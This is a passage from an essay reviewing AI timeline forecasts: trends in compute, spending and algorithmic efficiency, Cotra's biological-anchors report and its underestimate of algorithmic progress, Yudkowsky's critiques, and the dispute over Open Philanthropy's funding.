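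The third trend is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a given level of performance takes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed halves about every eight months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

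The estimates' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure was a guess and the third estimate is based on the price of running models, not training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware costs. Prices are also a noisy measure. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

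Small differences in a yearly rate become enormous over a decade:

| | Growth in one year | Growth if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.59 times | 100 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 54 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 280,000 times |
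| Training compute since 2010 | 4 times | 1 million times |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 10 million times |

The fourfold figure comes from Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Training compute doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010, and about every six months after that. Someone in 2010 who extended Moore's law for ten years would have expected a fixed sum to buy 32 to 100 times as much computing by 2020. The computing used to train AI models grew about a millionfold over the same period.

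### Did computing power matter for the reason people gave?

The broad claim that more computing power would bring better AI has held up very well. Our World in Data concludes that recent progress owes more to building larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. But the usual argument was that chips would become so cheap that anyone could afford as much computing power as a human brain has, and falling chip prices explain only a small part of what happened.

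Training compute is roughly the money spent multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Spending grew by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49. Together these imply that compute grew by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper chips for the rest. If we also include improvements in algorithms, at a factor of three a year, the share due to cheaper chips falls to about a seventh.

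That understates the importance of cheap chips, since companies might never have spent so much at the old prices. A training run that costs $1 billion on GB300s would have cost about $37 billion on P100s. Better algorithms also depend partly on better hardware, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this point in a discussion that Alexander quotes.

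Chess allows a rough comparison of hardware and software progress, but the result depends on which level of performance someone is trying to explain. Paul Christiano compared a modern program with the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern algorithms could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold, so hardware looked far more important. When he asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015, software looked far more important, because the old algorithms barely improve with that much extra computing power.

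The old forecasts also compared a computer with a working brain, whereas the largest machines have been used to train AI models. A computer that does 10¹⁶ operations per second, Kurzweil's figure for the brain, could have trained OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 in about a year. The same computer would need about 1,600 years to train xAI's Grok 4, whose training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is the largest that Epoch AI lists.

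Moravec doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He did not foresee that a company would pay far more to train a model once and then sell its services to millions of people.

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. If a training run costs $1 billion now, four more years of such growth would raise the cost to $150 billion, and six years would raise it to $1.8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks the current trends can continue until 2030. If budgets then stop growing, training compute will grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper, and the old kind of forecast may become more relevant again.

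### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy kept using comparisons with the brain after 2016. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, wrote a 169-page report that tried to fix some of their weaknesses. She asked how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, rather than run it. She announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and asked readers not to share it widely yet, because the numbers were still changing and did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view.

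The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that number each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how many operations the largest project could afford each year, as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow.
4. Find the year when the largest project can afford enough.

Cotra used six comparisons, or "anchors", for the first step. Three of them started from the computing power of the brain, which another Open Philanthropy report had estimated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten, assuming that engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. She then used data from past AI projects to estimate how much training a neural network of that size would need.

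The answer depends on the "horizon", the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. The horizon is about a second for someone playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for someone starting a company. Tasks with longer horizons require much more training.

Two other anchors treat human development, over a lifetime or through evolution, as a kind of training. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second does 10²⁴ operations over the roughly billion seconds of childhood and adolescence. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ operations per second per animal, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because other animals hardly affect the total. For the last anchor, Cotra assumed that the AI has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

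Cotra gave each anchor a weight. The medians below come from her assumptions for 2020, and the childhood one is well above the raw 10²⁴:

| Anchor | Median operations for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
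| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. Two years later Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more detailed model in 2023. It allowed for AI doing some of the research before it could do all of it. AI would then help to design better chips and algorithms, speeding up progress as human-level AI approached. Davidson thought that AI able to do every mental task might need 10,000 times as much training as AI able to do a fifth of them. The new model moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

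### The mistake about algorithms

Both medians now look late to many forecasters, and Alexander explains why, using John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra still got a surprising amount right. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Cotra expected the price of an operation to halve every two and a half years and the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Together these imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

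The big mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Davidson expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Crox used Epoch AI's figure of three times. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a task as broad as transformative AI. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have a lot to discover, than on easy ones like matching a system from 2012. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

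She had also assumed a limit on how much algorithms could improve, which was about a thousandfold by 2100 for the anchor she weighted most heavily. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would improve 729-fold in six years.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, where *effective compute* means the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

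| Growth in effective compute | Rate per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Crox's figures | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Crox's rerun of Davidson's full model gave 2030. Correcting one number does almost all the work.

The error also shows that Cotra's range was too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for important rates without allowing for uncertainty. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

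At Crox's rate, the choice of anchor matters much less than it used to. Allowing for five years of better algorithms, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. Effective compute would have passed the childhood anchor around 2024, and would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2027, the medium-horizon anchor in about 2030 and the evolution anchor in 2037. The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, but effective compute would reach it only 13 years later. The first date has passed without human-level AI, so the childhood anchor was probably too low. The later dates assume that budgets keep growing quickly, which becomes doubtful well before 2037.

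### Watts, moons and unknown locks

In a December 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was worthless. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI by asking when engineers will be able to supply a computer with 20 watts. That sounds absurd because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They know much less about how brains use computation, or how future AI will use it, but he argued that this ignorance does not make a comparison based on computation useful.

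Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when space travel will arrive. The scientist reasons that the moon travels through space, so people will presumably do the same once they can build a ship as big as the moon. He notes that ships have been doubling in length every 18 years. Alexander adjusted the numbers a little to make the predicted date 2052, the same as Cotra's.

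Karnofsky replied that he would take an argument about watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if it had reached roughly insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met conditions like these. In another post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful for setting rough limits on timelines.

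The years since have supported Karnofsky on one point. AI kept improving as companies used more computation to train it, whereas ships do not get nearer to space by growing longer. This shows that computation is a good measure of progress, but not that human-level AI will arrive at any particular multiple of the computation a brain or a nematode does. Cotra's successes came from forecasting prices and budgets, which have nothing to do with biology.

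Yudkowsky's other main argument was that AI researchers would find completely new methods. He reasoned that if algorithms had become only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, a researcher using 2006 methods with 50 times as much computing power should be able to match any modern system, but nobody could. The commenter Mark Xu answered that each method benefits from extra computing power only up to a point, and that a new method's main advantage is often that it keeps improving beyond that point.

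This is a good answer, but it supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint. If old methods stop improving, no single number can measure how much more efficient algorithms have become, because the gain depends on the level of performance. That is also why a study of 2012-level image recognition misled Cotra.

Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters choose a comfortable distance and then find numbers to fit. He cited a joke called Platt's law, that any forecast puts powerful AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. The date Kurzweil gave in 2001 was 22 years away, and so was the 2010 date that Yudkowsky attributed to Moravec's 1988 book. That date fits Moravec's hopes for supercomputers better than his later dates for cheap machines. When Matthew Barnett checked a larger set of forecasts, the pattern was unclear and depended on whether he included dates after 2100.

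In 2022 Alexander gave the report only faint praise, writing "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". He thought that human inventions usually come within a few powers of ten of nature's, and that more computing reliably leads to better AI. He also found that changing the weights and several assumptions moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. But he hadn't tried tripling efficiency every year, so his test made the result look more robust than it was.

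By 2026 he was more impressed, because Cotra had been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. He credited Yudkowsky with predicting that her dates were too late, but thought existing methods had improved faster than expected, without the new methods Yudkowsky had in mind.

Whether that is fair depends on what counts as a new method. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Alexander does not consider this a big enough change to vindicate Yudkowsky, but progress still sped up sharply because of a change that Cotra's model did not include.

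### Did long timelines misdirect the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) accused Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism of having expected AI too late and underestimated how likely it was to destroy humanity. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out better ones. His main examples were Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that put the risk at about 5%. He asked people who had been closer to the organisation to prove him wrong by showing that anyone with different views had real power over large sums before ChatGPT came out.

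One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 amounted to a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin. But the commenter thought this view made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually aim their work at the scenarios they can influence most, which are those where AI comes early.

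Another commenter made the same case more strongly. Many of the staff had expected AI sooner, or thought the risk was higher, and most of the safety money went to work aimed at those possibilities. The best evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 post, in which the case for prioritizing AI depended on at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. Someone who assumed AI was more than 30 years away would have made very different grants.

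Yudkowsky was not satisfied. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces, just as others start heading for the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance of its sinking within a week. He also argued that researchers know what their funders believe and tend to produce work that suits those funders. As an example, he described forecasters who gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

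The commenter with inside knowledge had seen the opposite. While working at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, this person asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion. The staff member wouldn't give one because they did not want grantees to copy it. That shows good intentions, though grantees could still read the published reports.

Other replies gave Yudkowsky some support. One recalled a private event in 2018 where people close to Open Philanthropy took early AI seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of encouraging others to build it. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's public statements may have sounded more relaxed than its advisers were. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lower figure partly because of the signal it would send.

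The replies are fairly convincing on the question Yudkowsky asked, because a funder that acts on a 10% chance of early AI can make many of the same research grants as one that considers it likely. The replies are less convincing about how quickly Open Philanthropy spent its money and what it told the public. A funder that expected AI around 2030 would have had good reason to spend faster in 2020 and to warn more forcefully that time was short.

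It is also too early to say whose dates were better. One commenter compared Cotra's median with Yudkowsky's more informal predictions, including a not entirely serious bet in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky will have been closer if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later, and put the chance of the earlier outcome at 55%. Yudkowsky objected that he had mostly said nobody knew the date, and had called Cotra's too late only because people pressed him to say which way it was off.

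Cotra's report also helped some people reach earlier dates than hers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject, but thought AI would need much less training than Cotra did. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce either 2028 or 2050, the date comes from the forecaster's intuition. He has a point about the choice of anchor but not about the growth rates, because people could measure those and found that Cotra's were wrong.

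### A good bet and good reasoning

In one sense, the 2014–2016 bet on AI risk has clearly turned out well. AI became important much sooner than most people expected, and a small field was already working on its dangers by then. Todd points out that 80,000 Hours recommended work on AI risk long before ChatGPT, and on preventing pandemics long before COVID-19. These two successes are encouraging, but anyone who warns about several disasters will seem to have had foresight if some of them happen.

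Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. A single outcome can't confirm or refute that estimate, or prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. If transformative AI does arrive by then, the result will favour an estimate of 10% over a sceptic's 1% by ten to one, but it will also favour 50% over 10% by five to one. Karnofsky's estimate would then look better than most people's in 2016, but still too low.

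The forecasts are better judged by the reasons behind them. Karnofsky argued that a few general methods might be enough for transformative AI, when many people expected each human ability to need its own. One basic method has since produced language models that write software, translate and answer scientific questions, so this part of the argument looks much stronger than it did in 2016. His argument from hardware was also sound, because he only needed to know that computers were not decades away from matching the brain's estimated power.

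80,000 Hours was right to emphasize the money going into AI in its January 2016 appeal, because spending then became the biggest source of growth in training compute. But it had treated the money as a sign that investors were taking AI seriously, and did not predict that companies would use it to train the same kind of model with a million times as much computing power.
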